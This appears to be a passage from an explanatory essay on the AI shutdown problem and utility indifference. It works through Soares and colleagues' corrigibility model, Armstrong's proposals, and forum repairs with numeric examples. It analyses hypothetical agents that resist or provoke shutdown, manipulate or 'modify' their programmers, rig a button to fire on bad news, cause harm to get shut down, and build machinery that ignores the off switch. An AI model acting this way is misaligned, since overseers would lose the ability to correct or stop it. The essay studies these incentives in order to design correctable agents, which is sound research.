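The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues first try this with a U_S that assigns a fixed utility, c, to shutting down after a press and a lower utility to anything else. On its own, U_S would lead to the same behaviour whether c were 1 or 1,000, but the size of c matters once U_S is combined with U_N, because the agent can then compare the utility of being shut down with that of carrying on.

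Suppose that the agent's default action is worth 100 according to U_N if nobody presses the button, and leaves a 50 per cent chance of a press. The agent could also manipulate the programmers. This takes some effort, so its normal work would be worth only 95, but it could lower the chance of a press to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. The expected utilities are then:

- default action: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × c = 50 + 0.5c
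- preventing a press: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × c = 85.5 + 0.1c
- causing a press: 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × c = 9.5 + 0.9c

| Reward for shutdown (c) | Default action | Preventing a press | Causing a press | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 93.5 | 81.5 | Prevents a press |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 | Takes the default action |
| 110 | 105 | 96.5 | 108.5 | Causes a press |

Preventing a press beats the default action when 0.4c is less than 35.5, i.e. when c is below 88.75. Causing a press beats it when 0.4c is greater than 40.5, i.e. when c is above 101.25.

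Theorem 1 is the general form of the lower limit. If an action costs the agent something under U_N but makes a press less likely, there is some value of c below which the agent will prefer it to the default. The proof finds the value by comparing the cost of manipulation with the gain. In the example, manipulation costs 5 in the half of cases where nobody would have pressed the button anyway, or 2.5 on average. In return, it turns a 40 per cent chance of receiving c into a 40 per cent chance of receiving 95. The agent manipulates if 0.4 × (95 − c) is greater than 2.5, so the limit is

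95 − 2.5/0.4 = 88.75.

Theorem 2 gives the corresponding upper limit for actions that make a press more likely, which here is 95 + 2.5/0.4 = 101.25.

If c is set too high, the agent wants people to shut it down, which Soares and colleagues consider potentially very dangerous. The programmers will press the button if the agent does something alarming, so an agent that can't reach the button itself has a reason to cause harm deliberately until they press it.

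*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes both failures in a small grid world. To reach a target tile, an agent must cross another tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. Pressing a button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse a request, the agent detours to press the button. If the designer instead rewards the agent for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to trigger more of them.

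### How exact the reward has to be

Any value of c between 88.75 and 101.25 works in the example, but the range is this wide only because manipulation reduces the agent's utility by a fairly large amount, 5 units. If the reduction were 1 unit, c would have to lie between 97.75 and 100.25, and if it were 0.1, between 99.775 and 100.025. Soares and colleagues make the same point in a footnote. It suggests that a fixed reward will fail sooner with a more capable agent, which can presumably manipulate people with less disruption to its other work.

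A later theorem of Thornley's, which Thorstad reports, fits this pattern. Thornley doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, only that its preferences meet certain consistency conditions and that it cares about the results of manipulating the button but not about the manipulation itself. Under these conditions, an agent with even a slight preference for what it expects without a press will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with even a slight preference for what it expects after a press will cause one.

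The theorems in the 2015 paper cover actions that lower U_N and change the chance of a press, but this isn't meant as a definition of manipulation. Soares and colleagues point out that some such actions are innocent. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, and its programmers might be less inclined to press the button as a result. The theorems also don't cover manipulative actions that leave U_N unchanged or raise it.

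This simple setting has an exact solution. The designer sets c to the most the agent could achieve under U_N if no one presses the button, which is 100 in the example. No action can then be worth more than 100, whether or not someone presses the button, and the default action achieves 100 in both cases.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested this kind of balance in a simulation. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build ten cars in each. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 to the agent. After the sixth step, the public will press a button to say that they no longer want petrol cars, and each one is then worth −2. The agent can give up one car in a time step to lobby the public for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the value of an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5, in increments of 0.5. The agent lobbied for a later press when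 this value was 1.5 or less, and for an earlier press when it was 2.5 or more. It didn't lobby when the value was 2, the same as a petrol car before the press. Values slightly above or below 2 would probably also have prevented lobbying, since lobbying means giving up a car, but Holtman's increments were too large to show this.

### When the right figure is unknown or changes

As with the chess robot, the designer rarely knows the right figure in advance. A figure that starts out right can also become wrong when the agent learns more, as Bostrom had pointed out about Armstrong's first filter. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to protect itself. After a loss, it would have a reason to get someone to press the button.

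Holtman points out that letting the programmers choose c when they press the button doesn't help, because the agent could then lobby them over the amount. He credits Armstrong's 2015 workshop paper with the insight that the agent can calculate the balance itself when the button is pressed.

### The correction term

Soares and colleagues adapt that idea to their model. They also allow U_S to be any function that favours shutdown, so it can take account of the agent's first action and, for instance, give a low score to an agent that has built a machine nobody can stop. The combined function is

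- U = U_N(a1, o, a2) if nobody presses the button,
- U = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if somebody does,

where the correction term is

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The first part is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a1 and nobody presses the button. It compensates the agent for what it would lose by being shut down, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part is the shutdown utility the agent expects if somebody presses the button. Subtracting it removes the agent's reason to cause a press.

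Suppose that U_S gives 20 points for a safe shutdown in the earlier example, whichever first action the agent takes.

| First action | Normal utility without a press | Chance of a press | f(a1) | Utility after a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 50% | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Preventing a press | 95 | 10% | 75 | 95 | 95 |
| Causing a press | 95 | 90% | 75 | 95 | 95 |

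The agent takes the default action. If U_S gave a million points for shutdown, f would be −999,900 for the default action and the last two columns would stay the same, so the designer no longer has to choose the size of the reward.

The agent can calculate f even though the definition looks circular. To know how much shutdown utility to expect, the agent has to know what it will do after a press. That depends on U, which includes f. But f depends only on the first action, which the agent has already taken by the time it chooses the second, so f adds the same amount to the value of every second action. If shutting down is worth 20 and carrying on is worth 0, a correction of 80 makes them worth 100 and 80, and shutting down is still better by 20. The agent can therefore find its best second action after a press from U_S alone, use that to calculate f, and then compare its possible first actions.

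The paper assumes, without saying so, that the button could be either pressed or left unpressed after every first action. If either outcome had a probability of zero, its average utility would be undefined. Armstrong had chosen a quantum trigger for his detonator in 2010 partly to avoid this problem, but a button that people press, and that the agent can influence, does not guarantee that both outcomes are possible.

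### How the corrected agent behaves

By Theorem 3, an agent that sees the button pressed will choose its second action exactly as a U_S-maximiser would, so it obeys the button and satisfies Requirement 1. The theorem follows from the argument about circularity.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Write v for E[U_N | no press; a1], the normal utility that the agent expects from a1 if nobody presses the button. Without a press, U is the same as U_N, so its expected value is v. With a press, its expected value is

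E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1) = E[U_S | press; a1] + v − E[U_S | press; a1] = v.

If q is the chance of a press after a1, the expected utility of a1 is

q × v + (1 − q) × v = v.

The chance of a press cancels out, much as the detonator's reliability did in Armstrong's 2010 proof. The agent ranks its first actions by v alone, so it won't accept any loss in v to make a press more or less likely. This covers both kinds of manipulation in Theorems 1 and 2.

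According to Theorem 5, the agent therefore chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed that nobody would press the button. If nobody does, it also chooses its second action as a U_N-maximiser. Like the AI with the detonator, it can act this way without holding that belief. It might know that one plan, worth 100 if completed, has a 99 per cent chance of making the programmers press the button, and that another, worth 90 if completed, has a 1 per cent chance. It will still choose the first plan. An ordinary U_N-maximiser that got nothing after a shutdown would value the plans at 1 and 89.1, and choose the second.

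The LessWrong post *a pedagogical guide to corrigibility* uses a casino game to show why. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which one they get. The attendant promises to adjust the blue box to match the red one. A player who puts $60 in the red box therefore gets $60 whichever way the coin lands, and one who puts in all $100 gets $100. The player does best to put everything in the red box, just as they would if they were sure of getting it.

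### Which requirements the agent meets

The agent meets Requirement 1, to shut down on command. It also appears to meet Requirements 2 and 3, since it won't accept any loss to prevent or cause a button press. But Theorem 4 doesn't rule out manipulation that raises v, and Soares and colleagues show that the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. It meets Requirement 5 if "otherwise maximises U_N" means acting as though the button won't be pressed. It fails Requirement 4 altogether, because it won't accept any loss to make sure its successors obey the button.

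Soares and colleagues say both before presenting the model and in their conclusion that they don't expect anyone to use these techniques to install a shutdown button in a real agent. They wanted a problem small enough to analyse formally, and thought it quite likely that an eventual theory of corrigible reasoning would look nothing like a combination of U_N and U_S. The correction term is also simpler than a working agent would need, because an agent that acts and observes many times needs a new bonus and a new penalty for every sequence of actions and observations it could have reached so far (a partial history).

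Most of the simplifications make the designer's job easier. The programmers can write any utility function, the agent follows it perfectly, and someone has already solved the problem of defining a safe shutdown. Poor engineering therefore can't explain a failure under these conditions, but the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility still could. Soares and colleagues suggest that this assumption might have to be abandoned.

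## The objection that the agent will press its button on bad news

The agent in *Corrigibility* ranks its first actions by v, the normal utility it expects if nobody presses the button. It won't accept any loss just to make a press more or less likely. But v is an average over only the cases where nobody presses, so the agent can raise it by choosing which cases those are. If it arranges for a press whenever things go badly, only the cases where things go well count towards v.

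### A coin and a mechanical arm

Soares and colleagues demonstrate this with a coin toss. In a single observation, the agent sees both whether the button has been pressed and how the coin landed. Heads is worth 10 in normal utility and tails is worth 0, and the agent cannot affect the toss. It can either watch or first build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin comes up tails.

If the agent watches, the coin has no connection with the button, so heads and tails are equally likely among the cases without a press:

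v = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin comes up heads:

v = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent therefore builds the arm, and would give up almost 5 units of utility to do so. The correction term shows where the extra utility comes from. Suppose U_S assigns 20 to a safe shutdown, and that if the agent only watches, there is some chance the button is pressed for reasons unrelated to the coin.

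| | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Correction term | 5 − 20 = −15 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Utility after heads and no press | 10 | 10 |
| Utility after tails and no press | 0 | Cannot happen |
| Utility after a press | 5 | 10 |
| Expected utility | 5 | 10 |

The agent doesn't need any false beliefs to make this choice. It knows that the coin is fair and that the arm will shut it down half the time. But shutdown after tails is now worth 10 to it, because the correction sets the utility of a press equal to the utility of no press, and the button now goes unpressed only when the coin comes up heads.

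The good outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. A gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 1,000, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of 0.001. If the agent can arrange for its button to be pressed whenever it loses, the gamble is worth 1,000 to it, and it would choose the gamble over a certain 999. A reader of Armstrong's 2010 post had described much the same trick with a lottery ticket.

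### What the agent might do to its programmers

An arm that presses the button on heads would have the opposite effect. The button would then go unpressed only on tails, so v would fall to 0, and the agent would give up almost 5 units to dismantle the arm.

The programmers' own reactions can work like this second arm. They want a button because U_N may contain mistakes, so an outcome that scores well on U_N may be what makes them press it. Suppose a plan has an even chance of success, and U_N assigns 100 to success and 0 to failure. The programmers would be appalled by success and always press the button after it, but never after failure, so v is 0. If the agent could make them tolerate success, v would be 50. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent would have an incentive to modify the programmers, and it would have that incentive in exactly the situation the button is for.

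An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after any bad news, so that the programmers shut it down. MIRI's 2025 account, reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, describes an AI that terrifies its user whenever it has a setback.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent performs it. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, only an action's effects count. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. On the usual telling, an evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the gene, though refusing does nothing to remove it. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that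 evidential decision theory promotes "an irrational policy of managing the news".

The comparison is loose, and Soares and colleagues say only that the behaviour "seems reminiscent" of the theory. Their agent could be a causal decision theorist and still build the arm, because the arm causes a press after tails and a press is worth 10 under the agent's utility function. That function includes the average over cases without a press, so changing the agent's decision theory but not the correction term wouldn't help.

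### Does the coin refute the 2010 proposal?

Neither text compares the two formulas on this point, but we can compare them from their definitions. The 2015 correction depends only on the agent's first action. Once the agent has built the arm, the correction sets the value of a press after tails using worlds where the coin came up heads. Armstrong's 2010 report makes a separate correction for each history up to the measurement X. Applied to the coin, this method would compare tails with tails, so a press after tails would be worth 0 and a press after heads 10, for an average of 5 with or without the arm.

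This finer correction can't simply replace f(a1) in the 2015 model. With the arm in place, tails always leads to a press, so "no press, given tails" has a probability of zero. The correction uses the average normal utility of those cases, but there are none, so calculating it would mean dividing by zero, as Armstrong had warned. The programmer would have to choose a value instead. If they chose 0, the agent would have no reason to build the arm, and if they chose 10, it would have the same reason as before.

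The 2010 proposal avoids this objection because the button and X are separate. The arm can press the button, but this only starts a quantum measurement, which occasionally leaves the AI running. If the coin lands tails and the AI survives, it gets 0, so an explosion after tails is also worth 0, and the AI gains nothing by using the arm. The coin example therefore doesn't refute the 2010 proposal, provided that the coin lands before the measurement and the AI can't influence the measurement's odds. It does refute an adaptation that dropped the sorting by history and let the press itself trigger the correction.

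The extent of the threat to programmers also depends on when the correction is calculated. Soares and colleagues don't work out the version for an agent that acts over many steps. If such an agent recalculated the correction after each observation, a setback it had already seen would lower the value of a press by as much as the value of carrying on, so it would gain nothing by frightening the programmers. The incentive would remain for news that arrives together with the press, as in the coin example, and for news that a device detects but the agent doesn't. MIRI's picture of an AI that terrifies its user after every setback fits a correction set in advance better than one recalculated after each observation.

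### What would have happened without the press

Soares and colleagues suggest that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might fix the fault, but they leave the details to future work. Suppose the agent has built the arm and the coin has come up tails. Conditional reasoning gives the utility of a typical case where nobody presses the button, which is 10. Counterfactual reasoning gives the utility the agent would have got this time if nobody had pressed the button. The coin would still have come up tails, so that utility is 0.

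Readers on LessWrong tried to turn this into a formula soon after the paper's release. A reply that appears to come from Soares proposed

- U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)] if nobody presses the button,
- U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)] if somebody does.

Here "do" means setting the button from outside without changing anything that led up to it. According to the reply, this seemed to meet all the paper's requirements, but MIRI's researchers were not too confident in it yet.

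Read literally, the formula still fails the coin test. E[U_N | do(no press)] is 5, because it averages over both ways the coin could land. Let s be the value of shutting down. Building the arm is then worth

0.5 × (10 + s) + 0.5 × (s + 5) = 7.5 + s,

while watching is worth 5 + s. The formula halves the gain from the arm without removing it. If the counterfactual also keeps the coin as it fell, the second bracket becomes s + 0, and both actions are worth 5 + s. A commenter discussing repairs of this kind noticed that an agent might still manage the news, now from both sides, and proposed comparing utilities for the same first action and the same observation.

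### Events an agent can't rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the counterfactual approach a more general form in 2017. They call an event "unriggable" if its probability, given everything the agent has done and observed so far, is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. The coin toss is unriggable, but a button press is riggable if the agent can build an arm to reach the button, because the agent can then influence the probability of the press.

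The distinction explains what goes wrong in the 2015 joint paper. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent that treats an unriggable event as impossible behaves exactly like one that gets a constant reward whenever the event occurs. The proof assumes that the agent cannot influence the event's probability. The joint paper's agent acts as if a press were impossible, but it can still decide when one happens, so the proof does not apply to it.

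Their own example is a robot at a concert venue. It hands out wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the attendees are old enough, and two-thirds of people look the age they are. The robot loses a point if it asks for ID. A human then checks one person in a hundred at random and corrects any mistake, and the robot loses a point for each correction. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

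If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it expects

−1/300 + 1/2 = 149/300,

or about half a point per person. If it gives one to everybody, it expects

199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99.

The wristband is supposed to show the robot whom to serve, but the robot can rig this signal, so it gives everybody a wristband to sell more drinks.

One remedy, the "policy counterfactual", makes the reward depend on what would have happened under a default policy chosen by the designer. At the concert, "has a wristband" becomes "would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". This depends only on the person's age, which the robot can't change, so the robot no longer gains by handing out extra wristbands. Serving someone who looks old enough is now worth about a third of a point (2/3 − 1/3), and serving someone who looks too young loses about as much. The default policy can be a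 poor one, such as always checking ID, which would earn the robot −1, because the robot never has to follow it.

This method would make a bad off switch, because the AI would shut down if its programmers would have pressed the button under the default policy, whether or not they actually press it. If the default policy were to sit idle, the programmers would have had no reason to press the button, so the AI would not shut down even if they did press it. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method doesn't suit people who want the event, here the button press, to give them actual control.

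For that purpose they offer the "causal counterfactual", which relies on two rare events that the agent can't rig. One can happen only if the real event does, and the other only if it doesn't. The agent's reward depends on these two events, but the agent can never rule both out. In the concert example, the events are a human check that finds a valid ID and one that doesn't. Drinks affect the robot's reward only in the one case in a hundred where a human has checked, and the robot can't influence who gets checked or how old that person is.

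The same construction works in the coin example. Suppose a hidden device has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button and an equal chance of disabling it. The agent's score is U_S in worlds where the device pressed the button, U_N in worlds where the device disabled it, and zero in the rest. The coin is fair in all of them, so the arm leaves the average normal utility at 5 in the worlds where the button is disabled. If the agent sees a press, it knows that the button was working, so U_N can no longer affect its score and it shuts down. But it must never learn that the device did nothing, because it would then have no reason to do anything.

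### The cost of relying on a rare failure

Both this device and the 2010 detonator make the agent plan for worlds that almost never happen. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, a post from May 2017, Armstrong pointed out that such worlds are odd. If people try to change an AI's goal and a freak event stops them, they will panic, try again or attempt to shut the AI down, so an AI that plans for this world is planning for a crisis.

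Armstrong would have preferred an AI that is indifferent between worlds where people choose one goal and worlds where they choose another. But people's choices depend on events, so the AI could again tie bad outcomes to the choice it wants to exclude. He calls this an "infinite improbability drive", a phrase from Douglas Adams that Fallenstein had used in the title of a 2014 post on utility indifference. The random trigger avoids this problem, but the designer has to accept the strange worlds the trigger produces.

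Subagents can bring the problem back in another form. A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference*, an Alignment Forum post about a further repair, imagined an AI that builds a subagent and then goes to sleep. The subagent receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, which it can turn into paperclips. It can also press a button that changes the original AI's goal from paperclips to staples. A subagent that never presses the button makes 5.5 paperclips on average. Under the 2015 correction, the AI would do better to build one that presses the button unless it receives 10 units, since the average over cases without a press would then be 10 paperclips. The commenter thought the repair in the post still suffered from a version of this "gerrymandering", even though the AI itself sees nothing after the start.

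### Bob's walk across London

The argument resumed after Raemon (2025) posted MIRI's account of the shutdown problem on LessWrong on 30 September 2025. A commenter claimed to have fully solved the narrow problem of switching an AI between two goals without giving it a reason to control the switch. They had thought of the solution within minutes, then learned that it closely resembled Armstrong's utility indifference with a known adjustment to prevent managing the news. Since Soares had taken part in the earlier discussions, the commenter wondered why MIRI still seemed to treat the problem as open.

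In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, including Bob, his destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral, and a device adjusts his reward so that he expects the same total as before. Suppose that at 11 pm he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral. He would expect £40 at the bridge but only £30 at the cathedral, so the device would add £10 if the button were pressed.

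Traffic can replace the coin in this example. Suppose that at 11 pm Bob is equally likely to be 20 minutes from the bridge or 50 minutes from it because of a jam. He would earn £40 in the first case and £10 in the second, for an average of £25. The 2015 correction would let him raise his average to £40 by arranging a press whenever there was a jam. The commenter's device takes account of traffic at the moment of the press, so a press during a jam leaves him expecting £10, and his average stays at £25.

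The payment resembles Armstrong's compensation for a change of goals, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call a "corrective reward". Their agent changes goals at a set time, while the commenter applies the same calculation to a button that anyone can press at any time.

The solution depends on the device having all the information Bob has. If Bob knows about the jam but the device has no data on it, the device will calculate as if he were 20 minutes from the bridge and add £10 for going to the cathedral. Pressing the button then raises Bob's expected reward from £10 to £40. The commenter suggests calculating the payment afterwards, using everything that happened, or setting Bob's reward by one fixed rule that covers every time and place of a press. Either would solve this problem in theory. For a real AI, the calculation would have to use the AI's own estimates, or others at least as good.

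With that condition, the commenter seems right that compensation at the time of the press removes the incentive to manage known bad news. But MIRI also wants the AI to preserve the button, whereas Bob won't spend even a second preparing for a change of destination. No reply from MIRI's researchers was visible under the comment in August 2026, so it isn't clear whether they dispute the commenter's narrow claim or consider it irrelevant.

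An indifferent agent may also bet badly. Soares and colleagues had already objected that Armstrong's version makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs, and so take bad gambles. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* claims to prove, more generally, that no agent can robustly and coherently meet two conditions. The first is a weak condition that an agent apparently has to meet to be robustly indifferent to an event such as shutdown. The second requires sensible preferences between actions that leave the event equally likely. If the proof is right, a designer can remove Bob's interest in the button only by accepting that Bob will make some foolish bets.

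## The objection that the agent will not preserve its off switch

An AI as indifferent as Bob could leave its shutdown button alone and still become impossible to stop, because it has no reason to keep shutdown working as it builds machines and rewrites its own code. Soares and colleagues thought this fault would be harder to fix than the incentive to manage the news.

### Theorem 6 on a building site

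Their example is an agent about to start a construction project. It will write the software that controls all the heavy machinery, and it can choose whether that software safely stops the machinery when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose that leaving out the stop function saves a little computing time, which adds 0.01 to U_N, but lowers U_S by a million points because the machinery would keep running after the agent had shut down.

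| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility without a press | 100 | 100.01 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 20 | −999,980 |
| Correction term | 80 | 1,000,080.01 |
| Total utility after a press | 100 | 100.01 |
| Expected utility | 100 | 100.01 |

The agent leaves out the stop function, even if someone will almost certainly press the button. The correction term is the expected normal utility minus the expected shutdown utility, so it grows by one point for every point the agent loses under U_S. More generally, by Theorem 6, the agent takes whichever of two actions has the higher normal utility, however small the advantage and however large the loss of shutdown utility. This is because, by Theorem 4, the agent ranks its first actions only by the normal utility it expects if no one presses the button.

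If including the stop function used no resources, the agent would be indifferent to it, and might include one for its own reasons, such as preventing collisions between cranes. But most safeguards use some time or computing power, and the agent won't spend even that on them. The same applies when it acquires hardware or starts new processes, so Armstrong's earlier answer about successors doesn't help here.

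### Why Requirements 4 and 5 conflict

A larger penalty in U_S would make no difference, since the correction would grow by the same amount. A different correction wouldn't help either if the agent still had to behave exactly like a U_N-maximiser before the button is pressed. A U_N-maximiser would take the extra 0.01 because it gives no weight to U_S, so any agent that copies its choices must do the same. To meet requirement 4, that it build only successors that obey the button, the agent would have to give up the 0.01.

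The two requirements are compatible if the word "otherwise" in Requirement 5 allows the agent to depart from U_N wherever Requirement 4 demands it. The designer must then decide how much normal utility a working off switch is worth. Soares and colleagues leave this question open, but they reject the answer "at all costs", because the agent might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. It is also unclear what would count as shutting down a building site safely. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the unfinished building could require parts of the agent to run for days.

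### Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's argument

Arbital attributes a version of the objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who raised it against the formula with θ. In the earlier chess example, θ was 110 − 20 = 90, and after someone pressed the off switch, the robot scored its shutdown points plus θ. If the robot deleted its shutdown routine, it could not earn shutdown points.

If θ stayed at 90, a press after the deletion would be worth 90 instead of 110, and the robot would have a reason to keep the routine. But a fixed θ goes out of date just as a fixed reward for shutdown does, so the designer has to let θ change. Arbital describes two ways this can go wrong:

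- The robot judges the future by its present θ. It then disapproves of later versions of itself that use a different θ, which makes it dynamically inconsistent.
- The robot allows for the recalculation in advance. It then sees that deleting the routine will raise θ from 90 to 110, so the deletion costs it nothing, and it behaves as if the normal utility function were the only one it had.

Arbital draws the lesson "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function", since θ subtracts the shutdown utility. The warning is useful, but the subtraction does harm here only because the robot's own actions can change the amount subtracted.

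### Whether Armstrong's version avoids the fault

After proving Theorem 6, Soares and colleagues remark that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, but still gives agents an incentive to act as if they had false beliefs and so to take bad gambles.

The first part of the remark doesn't fit the workshop paper as Armstrong published it. Before its goal changes from U_N to U_S, his agent chooses its actions by the U_N it would get if the random process blocked the signal. That utility is 100 for machinery that obeys the button and 100.01 for machinery that ignores it, so his agent also leaves out the stop function. In a footnote, Armstrong acknowledges that the agent might not be motivated to preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might create subagents without it. He also says that an AI indifferent to its off button may dismantle the button's setup to use as raw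 materials, so designers must combine indifference with "more active measures".

The four authors cite the paper as forthcoming and under a different title, so they may have had an earlier draft in mind. They may also have meant the method that assigns each world where the signal got through the same utility as a matching world where it didn't. That method subtracts nothing, but it uses only one utility function, so it wouldn't reward the agent for keeping its machinery stoppable either.

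The second part of the remark is accurate, but by Theorem 5 it applies equally to the joint paper's own agent.

### A fixed weight for shutdown

One repair is to let shutdown utility count before anyone presses the button. Arbital considers an AI that treats the chance of a press as 25 per cent, whatever the real chance is. In the notation of the joint paper, it gives an action a the score

0.75 × E[U_N | a, no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | a, press].

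On the building site, machinery that obeys the button scores 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80, and machinery that ignores it scores about −249,920. The AI therefore writes the stop function. It gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely, because the weights never change. The designer has relaxed Requirement 5, and the weights and the scale of U_S now determine how much the AI will give up to preserve shutdown.

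But both averages are still conditional on whether someone presses the button, and the AI can exploit this. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose U_N is 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits, while U_S gives 20 for a safe shutdown in either case. If the button has no connection with the asteroid, the AI's score is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.75.

If the AI seizes the button and commits to pressing it only when the asteroid hits, the cases without a press are all cases where the asteroid misses:

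0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80.

The AI acts as if it had reduced the chance of a strike to 25 per cent. The real chance is still 99 per cent, and the AI will almost certainly switch itself off when the asteroid arrives. It would likewise treat a lottery ticket as having a 75 per cent chance of winning. Arbital also suggests that fixing one probability by hand could interfere with how the AI learns from evidence, or bring it into conflict with its own later decisions.

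### Olah and Taylor's stable actions

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the real probability of a press. The AI looks for an action that is best when it treats the chance of a press as fixed at q, and that also makes the real chance q. Arbital first shows what happens if the AI keeps the conditional averages. Suppose the AI wants to avoid the asteroid strike under both utility functions and starts by assuming a 10 per cent chance of a press.

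| Chance of a press that the AI assumes | Plan that looks best | Apparent chance of a strike | Real chance of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Press only if the asteroid hits | 10% | 99% |
| 99% | Press only if the asteroid misses | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | Press only if the asteroid hits | 1% | 99% |

The AI then alternates between the last two plans and never finds one that is stable.

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal avoids this by using causal counterfactuals. The AI calculates U_N as if something outside the world had set the button to "not pressed", and U_S as if it had set the button to "pressed". Neither intervention affects the asteroid, so the chance of a strike is 99 per cent in both calculations, and the AI gains nothing by linking the button to the asteroid.

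The AI would also have a reason to keep its machinery stoppable. With a 1 per cent chance of a press, leaving out the stop function would gain it about 0.01 and lose it 10,000. This incentive weakens as a press becomes less likely, and below a chance of about one in a hundred million, the AI would leave out the stop function. There may also be no stable action. An AI that expects a press might take precautions that reassure its programmers, so they don't press the button, while an AI that doesn't expect one might skip the precautions and alarm them.

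Arbital raises a different doubt, that cutting the button off from its causes prevents the AI from using the real connection between a press and everything else, so the AI might assign the actual world a probability at or near zero. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, an Alignment Forum post, raises a similar worry about indifference methods that use such counterfactuals. An AI that ignores most of the real probability will have strange beliefs about how a button press relates to what people intend. It may have to plan for people who resort to bombs when the button fails to go down. The makers could promise not to use bombs, but the post describes this as brittle and unrealistic.

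The counterfactual formula that readers of *Corrigibility* worked out on LessWrong also counts shutdown utility before a press, and a commenter found a way to exploit it. Suppose someone offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of normal utility and receives 2 if its record of the button reads "not pressed". The agent knows the record will read "pressed" and it will lose 1. But the formula calculates normal utility as if the record had been overwritten with "not pressed", which turns the loss into a gain of 1, so the agent accepts.

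### Wanting to learn without wanting to manipulate

Armstrong's post *Learning values versus indifference* explains why it is hard to give an agent a reason to preserve its makers' control without also giving it a reason to abuse that control. Suppose the chess robot thinks its makers are equally likely to want chess or draughts. It can win ten games of either, but a win earns a point only in the game they want. If it guesses, it expects 5 points, and if it finds out first, it expects 10. It would therefore give up almost 5 points to protect the channel through which its makers tell it which game they want. Armstrong proves a general version of this, using the fact that free information can't lower the expected utility of an agent that uses it well.

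Suppose that the robot could win 20 games of chess but still only 10 of draughts. An honest answer is worth 15 to it on average, while getting its makers to say "chess" is worth 20. The robot has a reason to protect the channel and a reason to corrupt it, and indifference removes both.

Armstrong considered using compensation only to equalize the 20 and the 10, so that the robot would want to learn but not care what it learned. He couldn't get this to work. A reader asked whether it would be enough to rescale each goal so that the best possible policy scored 1 and the worst scored 0. After talking to Armstrong, the reader concluded that the agent's expected utility depends on what has already happened, so goals that are balanced at the start may not stay balanced.

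### Stratified indifference

In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong tried another compromise. In his example, an AI will pursue one of two goals, u or v. People will choose the goal later, and each is equally likely. The AI has a lottery ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can use the money to raise the value of the chosen goal to 1. Otherwise u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5.

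Under ordinary compensation, the AI could manage the news by making people choose u only if the ticket wins. This would be worth 1 to the AI whether or not the ticket wins.

Stratified indifference instead asks which goal people would have chosen if the AI had taken some default action. It scores each case by that goal, even if the AI's real action makes people choose the other one. Under the default action, half the cases count towards u and half towards v:

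0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325.

If the AI rigs the choice, the average for u stays at 0.1. The average for v falls to 0.5, because the AI now spends its winnings on u. The total is 0.3, so the AI does better not to rig the choice.

A reader disputed two of Armstrong's earlier figures. Armstrong had put the expected utility of v at 0.525, and the reader thought it should be 0.275. Both are correct, but 0.525 is the average value of v whether or not people choose it, while 0.275 counts v only when they do. Adding 0.275 to the 0.05 for u gives the AI's total of 0.325. The reader also calculated that rigging raises the chance of u to 55 per cent, whereas Armstrong had said that the chance falls. The reader was assuming that people still choose freely when the ticket loses. In Armstrong's plan they choose u only if the ticket wins, so the chance of u falls to 10 per cent.

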